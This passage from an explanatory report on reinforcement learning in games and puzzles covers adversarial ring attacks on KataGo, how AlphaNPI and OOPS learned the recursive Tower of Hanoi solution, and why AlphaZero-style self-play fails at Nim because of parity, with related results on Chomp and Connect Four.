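| A different type of network | Retrained ring attack | 78% | 65,536 |

In the gift attack, which was new, KataGo lets the adversary capture two stones for no good reason, in a position where KataGo would normally take one stone back. The superko rule forbids the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, and one of the adversary's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the moves the rule forbids.

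In each round of the nine-round defence, an adversary learned to beat the current KataGo, and KataGo then trained on a mixture of self-play and games against that adversary. The final version rarely lost to the adversaries from earlier rounds, but a new adversary, trained with less than 5 per cent of the computation used to train the defender, still beat it with another kind of ring. The rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them. People hardly notice these differences, and the same defence works against all the rings, but each variation was partly a new problem for the network.

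The last defence tested Wu's suggestion that a convolutional network learns a local procedure for deciding whether a group is alive, and that this procedure fails on large rings. The suggestion was plausible, given how long AlphaGo Zero had taken to learn ladders. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of an image directly. The program reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits, but it also lost to ring attacks. Even the original adversary, which had never played it before, won 2.5 per cent of games against it at 512 visits. The convolutional design therefore can't be the whole cause, although the researchers do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

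That leaves self-play as a likely cause. A program that only plays itself sees only the positions that two copies of it produce, and rings of this kind are normally very rare. If both copies misjudge them in the same way, neither is likely to play towards one, so training doesn't correct the error. In theory, idealised forms of self-play converge to a strategy that nobody can exploit, but real training stops long before it has covered everything an opponent might try. Playing an evenly matched opponent makes learning fast, but it may also preserve the blind spot.

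The defences did help. The table shows the separately trained attacker's win rate falling from 81 per cent to 4 per cent once the defended program searched more, whereas the original KataGo lost nearly every game at that level of search. Defending against any one known attack also took little computation, but finding new attacks to train on took 18 times as much. Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might close the gap, and they call for ways to find attacks with less computation. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes one candidate, MADRID, which searches for situations that make a program fail and does so without training an adversary.

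How much the weakness matters depends on the positions an opponent brings about. Professionals and amateurs had used KataGo for years as a sparring partner and analysis tool, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these flaws before. KataGo deserved its reputation among ordinary opponents, but its match results were averages over the positions those opponents brought about, so they didn't reveal an error that a beginner wouldn't make. A person who had lost a ring this way would probably watch for the next one, but KataGo's weights stay fixed once training ends, so the same plan works again in the next game. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that keep updating the program while someone is trying to exploit it.

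## Tower of Hanoi learned by trial and error

A program that starts with random moves at the Tower of Hanoi gets no reward until it has solved the whole puzzle once, which seldom happens by luck. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, got a result from every game. Starting the program from positions near the goal makes a first success more likely. Giving it part of the structure of the solution has worked much better, though this leaves it less to discover for itself. One system given such help practised on two discs and then solved the puzzle with twelve.

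### Waiting for the first reward

A solver that picks uniformly among the legal moves needs, on average,

E(n) = (3^n − 1)(5^n − 3^n) / (2 × 3^(n−1))

moves to bring n discs from A to C. Alekseyev and Berger prove this by watching for the moments when the whole tower stands on a single peg. Starting from a full tower on A, random moves put the tower back together somewhere after (3^n − 1)/2 moves on average. The chance that it then stands on C is 3^(n−1)/(5^n − 3^n). If it stands on A or B instead, the solver is in effect back at the start, so dividing the first quantity by the second gives the formula.

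| Discs | Shortest solution | Random moves until the tower is whole again | Chance that it is then on C | Random moves to solve the puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 13 | 1 in 11 | 142 |
| 5 | 31 | 121 | 1 in 36 | 4,305 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 29,524 | 1 in 493 | 14.6 million |
| 12 | 4,095 | 265,720 | 1 in 1,375 | 365 million |

When random moves first reassemble a ten-disc tower, it is back on its starting peg more than 99 per cent of the time. For a tall tower of n discs, the average number of random moves needed to solve the puzzle is close to 1.5 × 5^n, so each extra disc makes the random search about five times as long, while the shortest solution only roughly doubles in length.

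Solving ten discs by random moves takes about 14.6 million moves, which a computer can make in seconds, while twenty discs would take about 143 trillion. But a neural network learns little from one lucky success. In deep Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, a network estimates how much reward will follow each possible action. After a move, training adjusts the estimate towards a target, which is the reward just received plus a slightly reduced version of the best estimate for the new position. Before the first success, these targets contain only the network's own initial guesses. After it, information about the reward still has to spread back from the goal, position by position.

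Edwards, Downs and Davidson (2018), in *Forward-Backward Reinforcement Learning*, tested trial-and-error learning on two and three discs. The program gained 1 point for solving the puzzle and lost 0.01 for each step, so the scoring favoured short solutions but didn't indicate which moves led to one. An attempt at three discs ended after 100 steps. The network had nine actions, one for each combination of disc and peg, and at most three are legal in any position. If an illegal choice uses up a step without moving a disc, random play would take more than 400 steps on average to solve the puzzle, so most early attempts would end without a reward. Adding imagined steps backwards from the solved position improved on plain Q-learning, but both methods did worse with three discs than with two.

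### MuZero on near and distant problems

Tree search can help here, because a program that looks ahead may find the goal before its moves reach it. Andrews, Garibbo and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering brain-wide planning strategies with deep RL*, trained MuZero on the Tower of Hanoi. MuZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaZero, learns to predict the effects of its moves instead of being given the rules. One network turns its observations into an internal description of the position. A second predicts how a move changes that description and what reward follows. A policy network and a value network then guide a tree search through the predicted positions, much as in AlphaZero.

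The researchers sorted the problems into close, moderate and far by the number of moves needed to reach the goal. They tested the trained system on each group with different numbers of simulations per move. Next they reloaded the system and reset its value network to random weights, then did the same with the policy network.

Without a trained value network, MuZero did about as well as before on problems that started close to the goal or a moderate distance from it, but made about ten times as many errors on those that started far away. It needed many more simulations to make up the difference. This would make sense if the search can reach the goal by itself on close problems but has to stop early on far ones and judge an unfinished position, which is hard because some necessary moves look like steps backwards.

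Resetting the policy network did more damage, cutting performance by more than a factor of ten on all three groups and leading to many illegal or useless moves. Performance recovered only when the search had enough simulations to sort through the bad suggestions.

Andrews and colleagues were mainly interested in the brain. They compare the first pattern to damage to the prefrontal cortex, which leaves patients able to solve simpler problems but not complex ones, and the second to shrinkage of the cerebellum, which makes patients slower. Their short conference paper shows how search, policy and value each contribute to solving small problems. It doesn't give the number of discs, and it reports no test of length generalisation, which would require towers taller than those in training.

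### AlphaNPI: from two discs to twelve

*Learning Compositional Neural Programs with Recursive Tree Search and Planning* (Pierrot et al., 2019) introduces AlphaNPI, a system based on the Neural Programmer-Interpreter, a 2016 network that carries out a program by calling smaller programs. The original network learned from demonstrations that spelled out every call. AlphaNPI instead finds the calls by tree search, without demonstrations, using a training loop adapted from AlphaZero.

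For the Tower of Hanoi, each peg has a role: source, auxiliary or target. The library contains five programs:

- MoveDisk moves the top disc from the source to the target.
- One swap instruction exchanges the roles of source and auxiliary.
- Another exchanges the roles of auxiliary and target.
- Stop ends the current program.
- TowerOfHanoi moves the whole tower from source to target.

Only TowerOfHanoi has to be learned, and it may call the other four or itself.

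Every program except Stop has a condition that must hold before it starts. For example, TowerOfHanoi requires all the discs to be on the source peg, and MoveDisk requires the move to be legal. When TowerOfHanoi ends, a second test checks whether all the discs are on the original target peg and every peg has its original role back. The reward is 1 if the test passes and 0 if not, with a small discount for long sequences. The reward is still sparse, but it comes after a much shorter sequence than the full list of moves.

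Unlike AlphaZero, AlphaNPI opens a new search tree when its search picks a program that is not a basic action. If TowerOfHanoi has called itself, the environment removes the largest disc and starts a smaller puzzle, using the current roles of the pegs as the starting roles. If the inner program passes its final test, the environment puts the disc back and the outer search treats the whole call as a single action. If the inner program fails, AlphaNPI discards the entire attempt, because the outer sequence may have been correct and should not count as a failure.

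The sequence that works for two discs is:

1. Swap auxiliary and target.
2. Call TowerOfHanoi on the smaller tower.
3. Swap auxiliary and target back.
4. Move the largest disc from source to target.
5. Swap source and auxiliary.
6. Call TowerOfHanoi on the smaller tower.
7. Swap source and auxiliary back.
8. Stop.

This is the recursive method from the start of the report, with role swaps in place of peg names. Pierrot and colleagues trained AlphaNPI on two discs, which took about two hours on a laptop. In tests with 2, 5, 10 and 12 discs, one trained agent solved the puzzle every time, both with search and with the network alone.

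AlphaNPI also has a curriculum, an order in which it learns its programs. It starts with the lowest level of the library, practises most on the programs it fails most often, and moves up a level when its average reward on every program so far has passed 0.97. AlphaNPI has only one program to learn for the Tower of Hanoi, so the order matters more for sorting lists, the other task in the paper. For the puzzle, the useful part of the curriculum was starting with two discs.

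### What the designers supplied

AlphaNPI's network receives only five yes-or-no facts about the puzzle: whether each of three moves between the pegs is possible, whether there is only one disc, and whether the puzzle is solved. At the start, a tower of twelve discs therefore produces the same input as a tower of two. In testing, AlphaNPI always takes the same actions when given the same input, so it begins the same eight-step sequence for both.

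Pierrot and colleagues use this to prove that if the agent solves one disc, and solves two with the sequence above, it will solve any number. With three discs, each self-call is a two-disc puzzle, which the agent can solve, and the observations between the calls are the same as before. It therefore completes the same eight steps and solves the puzzle. The same argument extends to four discs, then five, and so on, so the agent only needs to be checked on one and two discs.

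The proof doesn't cover every agent that learns to solve two discs. If MoveDisk replaces both self-calls, the sequence is just as long and still solves two discs, but it fails for three. Since the two-disc puzzle doesn't favour the general solution over this one, the designers encouraged recursion by subtracting 0.9 from the reward of any solution in which the program did not call itself.

AlphaNPI's designers also supplied the labelled pegs, the swaps, the step that removes the largest disc, and an input that hides everything that depends on the tower's height. AlphaNPI had to put five instructions in the right order over eight steps, which allows at most 390,625 sequences. This is still a real search problem with a sparse reward, and AlphaNPI solved it without examples, but the idea that a tall tower contains a smaller one came from people.

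Pierrot and colleagues point out that parity makes a general move-by-move rule very hard for a neural network to learn. The recursive version also handles parity, because each nested call swaps the target and auxiliary pegs, so the smallest disc gets the correct target without any counting.

The sorting experiments indicate roughly how much the hierarchy contributed. AlphaNPI learned bubble sort, which passes through a list repeatedly and swaps neighbours that are out of order. In the main version, it first learned small programs, such as "compare and swap", then a program for one pass, and finally the full sort. In the control version, it had only the basic actions, which moved one of two pointers or swapped two elements.

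| Version | Longest list in training | Length tested | Success with search | Success without search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic actions only | 4 | 3 | 94% | 78% |
| Basic actions only | 4 | 4 | 42% | 22% |
| Basic actions only | 4 | 5 | 10% | 5% |
| Basic actions only | 4 | 6 | 1% | 1% |
| Hierarchy, not recursive | 7 | 20 | 100% | 85% |
| Hierarchy, not recursive | 7 | 100 | 40% | 10% |
| Hierarchy, recursive | 4 | 100 | 100% | 10% |

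Without the hierarchy, AlphaNPI failed on most lists of length four, which were in its training range, so it had trouble learning the task, let alone generalising to longer lists. This is probably because the solutions are long. By the researchers' count, sorting n numbers takes about 5n² basic actions, or 80 for four numbers, but only 2n calls once the system has a program for one pass and another for returning to the start. The researchers did not run an equivalent test without the hierarchy on the Tower of Hanoi, where the number of basic moves grows much faster.

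The last row is the best evidence that recursion itself helps. The recursive version practised on shorter lists than the non-recursive one but, with search, sorted lists of 100 every time. Cai, Shin and Song (2017) had explained why this is possible in *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*. A recursive program has base cases, which it handles directly, and rules that reduce a larger case to smaller ones. If a network gets both exactly right, it generalises perfectly. That condition is strict, and without search the recursive sorter succeeded on only 10 per cent of the longest lists. Cai, Shin and Song trained their networks on demonstrations of the recursive calls, which AlphaNPI did not need.

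### Finding the recursion without being given it

In reinforcement learning, a reusable piece of behaviour is called an option. It specifies where the behaviour may start, which actions it takes and when it stops, much like the programs in AlphaNPI's library. *Discovering Temporal Structure* (2025), an overview of the field, calls the problem of constructing options automatically "option discovery".

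OOPS, a program-search system that Schmidhuber describes in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, found the recursive Hanoi solution in 2002, 17 years before AlphaNPI. It has no neural network and instead generates programs in a small programming language, giving each one running time in proportion to its probability, which depends on the instructions it contains. When a program solves the current task, OOPS stores it, and later programs can reuse it or make its instructions more probable.

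Schmidhuber reports that traditional reinforcement learning had solved the puzzle with three discs in 1986, and that another learning system had solved it with five. His own system, OOPS, at first failed to get beyond three discs in a week on a personal computer. He then gave it an easier task that also has a recursive solution, writing n ones followed by n twos. OOPS found a general program for this in about 0.3 days. About three days into the whole run, while working on three discs, it found a ten-instruction program that calls itself twice and solves the Tower of Hanoi for any number of discs. Schmidhuber ran the program on up to 30 discs, which takes more than a billion moves.

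The first three instructions of the Hanoi program raise the probability of the instructions in the program for the easier task, though the Hanoi program doesn't use that program as a part. Several of the earlier program's instructions are needed to define a procedure that calls itself. Schmidhuber estimates that this increase in probability made the search about a thousand times faster, and that without it the search would have taken years.

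OOPS also had help from Schmidhuber, who represented the pegs by their roles, supplied instructions for moving a disc and swapping roles, gave the program the number of discs, and made these instructions easier for the search to reach. But most of the language's 73 instructions were irrelevant to the puzzle, and the environment did not remove the largest disc, so OOPS had to construct the recursion itself. Its result is stronger evidence of discovery than AlphaNPI's, although it depended on a language in which the solution is only ten instructions long.

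More recent robot systems learn how the puzzle works and leave the sequence of moves to a planner. *Few-Shot Neuro-Symbolic Imitation Learning for Long-Horizon Planning and Acting* (2025) extracts symbolic rules from demonstrations with three cubes and three pegs, then applies them to arrangements of up to seven cubes and five pegs. In *Vector-Quantized World Model* (2026), a robot arm collects its own data by moving the discs around and learns which changes are possible. It then chains these changes into the 15-move solution for four discs and completes all 15 moves.

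Four discs allow only 81 positions and 120 moves between them, so a robot could plausibly try most of the moves during play. Ten discs allow 88,572 moves. A planner can search for a path through these moves without first solving the puzzle by chance, but the search grows as discs are added. Schmidhuber reports that planners of the time tended to fail above 15 discs, whereas a program that has the recursive solution only needs more running time.

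### Imitating complete solutions

A simpler way around the sparse reward is to train a network to copy correct solutions, which gives it feedback on every step. But the network may still not learn a method that works on taller towers.

Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, trained two small language models on shortest solutions for one to seven discs. Given the current position and the goal, a model had to write the next position, without any hierarchy. Of the nine held-out puzzles in this range, the better model solved only the one with a single disc. It solved none with eight to ten discs. On Block World, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks, the same type of model solved 81 per cent of the problems larger than those in training.

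One pass over the discs determines the next move from any position in the Tower of Hanoi, so Mannem and colleagues go too far when they conclude that a direct mapping from one position to the next cannot represent the recursion the puzzle requires. The exponential length of the solution also cannot explain failure on two-disc puzzles, which take three moves. A shortage of examples seems more likely, since their Tower of Hanoi data up to seven discs contained only 42 puzzles, six for each number of discs, against 549 for Block World.

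Malach, Saremi and colleagues (2025), in *To Infinity and Beyond*, gave their networks far more help and got further. They trained five types of network on written-out solutions for up to eight discs. The solutions alternated between moving the smallest disc and making the only other legal move. Each network wrote out every move and the new position, and could read back what it had written through a pointer that moved one symbol at a time. All five types solved eight discs every time. Only Mamba, a design with a memory of fixed size, solved more than eight. The best of ten Mamba networks, which differed only in their random starting point, solved twelve discs 49 per cent of the time.

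A twelve-disc solution in this format is more than 385,000 tokens (short pieces of text) long, and one wrong token makes it fail. If errors are independent, a success rate of 49 per cent means about two errors per million tokens. The ten Mamba networks all predicted at least 99.75 per cent of the tokens correctly, yet their success rates varied widely. Success therefore depended partly on tiny differences in accuracy that a normal measure of training progress would hardly show.

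The training examples also showed how to determine whether the number of discs was odd or even. Before the first move, the pointer ran along the stack of discs while the network wrote B and C alternately, and this determined where the smallest disc should go. The network had to carry out this count on taller towers, but it didn't have to discover that a count was needed.

The recursive method generalised less well in these experiments. After training on up to seven discs, the best network solved nine-disc puzzles 83 per cent of the time, and Mamba got no further than eight discs. AlphaNPI implements recursion differently, which could explain why its results seem to contradict these. Malach and colleagues' network built the solution for each height by copying out the entire solution for the previous height twice, with the peg names changed, so it had to handle ever longer lists of moves. AlphaNPI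 handled eight steps at every level and did not process the moves inside a call.

*Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) describes a way to give language models a similar separation. The model can write a call that contains a smaller problem. This pauses the current text and opens a separate one, called a frame, where the model works on that problem and may make further calls. When the model returns an answer, the frame closes and only the answer is added to the earlier text. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) studies how such models learn and stresses that the model reads only the active frame at each step.

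For the Tower of Hanoi, the separation would help only if each call returned a short answer. Returning the full list of moves would make the calling frame grow exponentially again. If the moves stayed in the inner frames and each call returned only a confirmation, every frame could remain as short as AlphaNPI's eight steps.

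## Nim: a simple game on which the Go method fails

Like the Tower of Hanoi, the two-player game Nim has a short, exact rule for perfect play. It also has two features that made Go suitable for self-play: every game ends with a winner, and the learner always has an evenly matched opponent. Yet Zhou and Riis found in *Impartial Games* (2022) that AlphaZero's method failed to master Nim on a board with only 645,120 positions, not many more than the Tower of Hanoi has with twelve discs. The journal *Machine Learning* published the latest version of their study in 2026.

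Nim lacks Go's tendency for similar positions to have similar values. If the player to move is losing, adding or removing a single counter anywhere gives that player a winning position.

### The rules and the nim-sum

The game starts with several heaps of counters. On each turn, a player takes one or more counters from a single heap. Whoever takes the last counter on the board wins.

To find out who is winning, write the heap sizes in binary, one below the other. Under each column, write 1 if the column contains an odd number of 1s and 0 if it contains an even number. The result is the nim-sum. For heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 it looks like this:

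| Heap | Eights | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The player to move can force a win unless the nim-sum is zero, and the winning moves are the ones that make it zero. Here the eights column has to change, and only the heap of nine has a 1 there. Flipping that heap's digits in the two columns with an odd number of 1s turns 1001 into 0000, so the winning move is to take all nine counters.

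The rule works because a move changes exactly one heap, and so switches at least one column between odd and even. Any move from a nim-sum of zero therefore leaves a nonzero nim-sum. From a nonzero nim-sum, a player can always leave zero by choosing a heap with a 1 in the leftmost odd column and flipping that heap's digits in every odd column. The leftmost digit to change goes from 1 to 0, so the heap gets smaller and the move is legal. The empty board has a nim-sum of zero, so the player who keeps leaving zero eventually takes the last counter.

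### Why parity is hard to learn

Each column of the nim-sum is a parity calculation. For a string of n binary digits, the parity function is

f(x₁, …, xₙ) = (x₁ + … + xₙ) mod 2

which is 1 if the string has an odd number of 1s and 0 otherwise. If someone covers one digit of a random string, the others say nothing about the answer, even if there are 99 of them. The hidden digit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and it decides the parity. Covering a corner of a Go board, by contrast, usually leaves enough to make a decent guess at who is ahead.

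This is bad for gradient training, which adjusts a network's weights in whatever direction slightly reduces its errors. A network can normally start with a rough clue and refine it, but a random string contains no rough clue to its parity. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) summarises a proof of this by Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah. Suppose the correct answer depends on the parity of some unknown subset of the n digits. The variance of the gradient across the 2^n possible subsets is at most C/2^n, where C is the same for every subset. For 30 digits, that is about a billionth of C. The gradient points in almost the same direction whichever subset is correct, so the network learns almost nothing by following it. In their experiments, a network given 30 digits did no better than guessing.

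The proof assumes that all strings are equally likely, but the choice of examples makes a big difference. In a test that OpenAI proposed, an LSTM (a network that reads a sequence one item at a time and keeps a memory) failed to learn parity from 100,000 random strings of 50 digits. It succeeded when the strings had random lengths between 1 and 50, presumably because it could learn the short ones first. Self-play in Nim might provide a similar mixture of easy and hard examples, since the board empties during each game.

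But self-play also produces wrong labels, because a player in a lost position can still win if the opponent blunders. Zhou and Riis simulated this by training an LSTM on parity with a mixture of easy and hard strings, some mislabelled. The share of wrong labels fell as the network became more accurate, as it would in successful self-play. With strings of length 20, the network could still learn if 45 per cent of the labels were wrong at the start, but with length 100, anything above 5 per cent could prevent learning.

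### AlphaZero's method on three Nim boards

For the main study, Zhou and Riis wrote their own version of AlphaZero so that they could compare its network with the nim-sum throughout training. Their boards had five, six or seven heaps, with 1 counter in the first heap, 3 in the second, 5 in the third and so on. The network received a 1 for every counter still on the board, a 0 for every counter removed, and a −1 between heaps. They used an LSTM because it can in principle compute parity perfectly, and it output a policy and a value estimate. Training ran for around 500 rounds, each with 100 new self-play games.

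| Heaps | Positions | Simulations per move | Elo rating against earlier versions | Policy accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 50 | Rose quickly | Well above random | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | 60 | Rose more slowly | Smaller advantage over random | Just over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | 100 | Stalled after about 420 rounds | Almost the same as random | About 50% |

Policy accuracy is how often the network's top-ranked move was a winning one. Value accuracy is how often the value estimate had the right sign, positive for a won position and negative for a lost one. The training loss fell on all three boards, so the networks got better at predicting the moves the search chose and the results of their own games. But on seven heaps, this hardly helped them to recognise good positions.

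Even the 90 per cent on five heaps may not mean much. The first four heaps have 384 possible combinations of sizes, and for each of them exactly one size of the fifth heap makes the nim-sum zero. Only 384 of the 3,840 positions are lost for the player to move, so a network that predicted a win from every position would also score 90 per cent. The tests on six and seven heaps used 10,000 random positions, and such a network would score about 92 and 94 per cent on them if every position was equally likely to be drawn. The networks probably didn't learn to do this, because the winner and the loser take turns, so about half the positions in any self-play game are labelled "lost". Early in training, when both sides play almost at random, many of those labels must be wrong.

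At the start of the five-heap game, the policy network gave a probability of 97.9 per cent to the winning move, taking all nine counters from the largest heap. But with heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, it gave 97.4 per cent to taking eight from the largest heap, which loses, when the winning move is to take seven. The value network correctly rated the position after the losing move as bad, but the search tried the winning move only about nine times in more than four million simulations. At most 2,880 different positions can arise from there, so a program that checked them all would have found the win almost immediately.

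In a six-heap position where the four moves the policy rated most probable all lost, the search still found the winning move, which had over half of the visits after 65,536 simulations and 99 per cent after four million. At the start of the seven-heap game, however, the policy gave nearly the same probability to every move, and the value estimates were all close to zero. Three moves win there, and after four million simulations two of them had only 1.2 and 0.7 per cent of the visits. (The paper gives the third as taking seven from the heap of nine, but by the nim-sum it should be taking three.) Averaging corrects many of the network's errors in Go, but it doesn't help if the estimates contain no information.

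### Replacing the network, then replacing the game

Zhou and Riis ran two controlled experiments on the five-heap board to find out whether the learning algorithm or the network caused the failure. In the first, they replaced the network with a lookup table that stored a separate policy and value for every position. They kept self-play, search and all other settings the same. The table's policy reached about 80 per cent accuracy, roughly twice the network's. This is good evidence that, on this board, self-play and search produced usable training targets and the network failed to learn a good policy from them.

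The table's value estimates were only about as accurate as the network's. The researchers conclude that networks generalise values more easily than policies, but that doesn't follow if predicting "won" every time would be just as accurate.

A lookup table can't generalise, so its training data must include nearly every position, preferably many times. Random five-heap games last about ten moves, so 500 rounds would provide around 500,000 positions, or an average of 130 visits to each one. With seven heaps and about 16 moves per game, each position would get little more than one visit on average. The experiment therefore doesn't show that self-play provides good enough data on the larger board, where the failure was worst.

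The second experiment used the same network but changed the game. One player could take counters only from the heaps of 1, 5 and 9, and the other only from the heaps of 3 and 7. Whoever ran out of counters lost. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time to make them last, and parity is irrelevant. The network learned this within ten rounds from the same kind of input, which shows that the program worked and the network could process the board. But removing parity also removed nearly all the difficulty, since taking one counter is always best. A game as intricate as Nim that didn't depend on parity would have been a better comparison.

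### Champions, experts and a chess position

A program can win from the start of a game without understanding most of the positions that the rules allow. Zhou and Riis distinguish two levels of mastery:

- A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the standard starting position.
- An expert plays the best move in every position that can legally arise.

They illustrate the difference between a champion and an expert with a Nim board that has one heap of two counters and 100 heaps of one. The first player wins by taking both counters from the larger heap. After that, each move can only remove a single counter, so neither player has any real choice. A champion needs to know only the opening move. An expert must also know how to play when the heap of two remains and some of the single counters are gone, and the right move then depends on whether the number of single counters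 left is odd or even. Once a program always opens correctly in self-play, it no longer reaches these positions, so it has little chance to learn how to play them.

KataGo isn't a champion in this strict sense, because it loses to the ring attacks from the normal starting position. A rising Elo rating doesn't prove that a Nim program is one either, because the rating compares the program only with earlier versions of itself. In Queen Mary University of London's *AI's game-playing still has flaws, research shows*, Riis makes the more modest point that a program can become competitive while still missing the best move in many positions.

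Zhou and Riis tested whether parity also causes trouble in an ordinary game, using Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program built on AlphaZero's method. They constructed a position in which the right-hand side of the board is bad for whoever has to move there, so the players use up their spare pawn moves on the left, much as in a small game of Nim. White wins by moving a pawn from c3 to c4. Leela's policy network gave this move a probability of 20.7 per cent, and gave 50.4 per cent to a different pawn move that loses. Its value network judged both moves correctly, giving White a 90 per cent chance of winning after the correct move and 18 per cent after the other. The search preferred the correct move after examining only three positions.

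This is fairly weak evidence of a problem with parity in chess, because it is one artificial position and only one of the network's two outputs was wrong. Leela made a worse mistake in a real game, where it missed a forced checkmate in five moves even after searching more than a million positions. That mistake shows that the policy can keep the search from finding a good move, but the position doesn't obviously involve parity. In most chess positions the value network is informative enough for a short search to correct the policy, but in seven-heap Nim neither the policy nor the value output was informative enough to guide the search.

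### A perfect teacher for Chomp and Connect Four

Nim is an "impartial" game, meaning both players have the same moves available. According to the Sprague–Grundy theorem, every position in a finite impartial game where the last player to move wins is equivalent to a single Nim heap. The size of that heap is the position's Grundy number, which is the smallest whole number, starting from zero, that isn't the Grundy number of any position one move away. As in Nim, a player wins by always leaving a position whose Grundy number is zero.

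In *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*, Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) tested AlphaZero's method on Chomp, which is an impartial game, and Connect Four, which isn't because each player has their own colour. Chomp starts with a rectangle of squares. Players take turns removing a square, along with everything below it and to its right, and whoever has to take the top-left square loses. Both games have programs that play them perfectly, so the researchers could check every move.

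They trained three versions. One was plain AlphaZero. Another, used only for Chomp, also received the two previous positions. The last had an extra term in its loss:

−λ Σ q(a) log p(a)

Here p(a) is the network's probability for move a, and q puts almost all its weight on the perfect player's best moves. This directly rewards the network for giving those moves high probability. The search and the value targets stayed the same.

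On square Chomp boards, plain AlphaZero made the right move on every winning turn of the games that the researchers printed. A player can win on these boards with a simple trick, taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves a row and a column of equal length, and then copying on one whatever the opponent does on the other. The printed games follow exactly this pattern. After the first move, the game is in effect Nim with two equal heaps, which a player can win by comparing the heaps, without binary arithmetic.

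On rectangles one square longer in one direction, the trick doesn't work, and the program got its first move wrong in all 60 test games on each board. The last column of the table shows results from positions reached by random moves.

| Game | Training | Games without a mistake | Correct moves in those games | Correct moves from random positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp, 9×10 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 61% | 17 of 34 |
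| Chomp, 9×10 | With previous positions | 0 of 60 | 48% | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp, 9×10 | With perfect player | 34 of 60 | 95% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | Plain | 0 of 60 | 47% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With previous positions | 0 of 60 | 46% | 10 of 35 |
| Chomp, 10×11 | With perfect player | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four | Plain | 0 of 60 | 79% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four | With perfect player | 0 of 60 | 85% | 43 of 56 |

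The perfect player's help made a large difference in Chomp. On the 10×11 board, the program played perfectly from the start but got six of the 35 random positions wrong, so it behaved like a champion without being an expert. In Connect Four, the help delayed the first mistake by about four moves on average, but every game still contained at least one. Kong and colleagues call this "near-perfect play" in their conference abstract, which is too generous for a program that missed the best move in nearly a quarter of the random positions.

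The network and its input were the same with and without the perfect player, so plain AlphaZero's failure on Chomp can't be due simply to the network's inability to represent good play. But the Chomp programs trained on only 7,000 self-play games, compared with 4.9 million for the three-day AlphaGo Zero. Perhaps plain self-play would have learned to play well with more training. Kong and colleagues accept that they haven't isolated the cause, and suggest varying the search, the network and the weight of the extra term.

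### Networks, training signal or encoding?

Zhou and Riis mainly blame the networks, while Kong and colleagues suspect the training signal. Nim can help separate these explanations because the nim-sum can provide a perfect label for any position. In *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, Riis (2024) trained two networks on a million examples from a game with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters. He marked every winning move and wrote the heap sizes in binary to make the task easier. Both networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, but one received only the current position, while the other also received the position before the opponent's last move.

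The first network never got more than about 8 per cent correct, which was close to chance. The second reached more than 99.99 per cent. All the labels were correct, so labelling errors can't explain the first network's failure.

The previous position helps so much because Riis built the examples so that its nim-sum was always zero. For example, heaps of 3, 5 and 6 have a nim-sum of zero. If the opponent reduces the 6 to 1, that heap changes in binary from 110 to 001, so all three digits flip. The reply has to flip the same three digits in another heap, which can be done by reducing the 5 (101) to 2 (010). The network therefore only has to compare the old and new sizes of one heap and make the same flips in another, without working out the parity of each digit across all 20 heaps.

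This leaves the second network far from expert. If the previous nim-sum wasn't zero, copying the opponent's change doesn't make it zero now, so the trick lets a player keep a winning position but not find one. Riis also had the two kinds of network play each other from random positions, using versions saved at ten stages of training. Without search, the networks that were given two positions won only 59.6 per cent of 1,000 games. With 200 simulations per move, they won 79.5 per cent of 200 games. Some of those versions had barely been trained, but the two-position networks probably also lost games because they had no useful previous position at the start. The trick doesn't work in Chomp either, because one move can change many rows at once, which may be why earlier positions didn't help there.

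Riis also proves that networks with a fixed number of layers and weights from a fixed range can't compute the nim-sum for an unlimited number of heaps. The proof doesn't rule out a network that can do so for any particular board. In *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (2026), a network with 4,323 weights, all set by calculation instead of training, plays three-heap Nim perfectly in all 512 positions with up to seven counters per heap. In one of Zhou and Riis's tests, an LSTM with just 16 units learned to compute the parity of 20-digit strings. An LSTM can update a running answer after each digit, whereas Riis's networks had to combine all 20 heaps in a few layers.

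No single cause seems to explain the failure. The network, the labels and the encoding all affect whether training can find the rule, and fixing one of them is sometimes enough. Perfect labels were enough for full games of Chomp on one board, but not for 20-heap Nim when the network's input was a single position. Self-play on seven heaps had both wrong labels and a difficult encoding, and the search couldn't make up for how little the network had learned.

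Zhou and Riis say they aimed to diagnose the problem, not to prove that AlphaZero can never master Nim. Their runs were also small, with around 50,000 games per board and at most 100 simulations per move, compared with AlphaGo Zero's 1,600. More computation might well solve seven heaps, since a program could store the answer for every position. Storing answers would be a poor solution for 50 heaps, because the number of positions is astronomical, yet a person with a pencil can still work out the nim-sum in a few minutes.

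## Rubik's Cube, sliding tiles and the Andrews–Curtis problem

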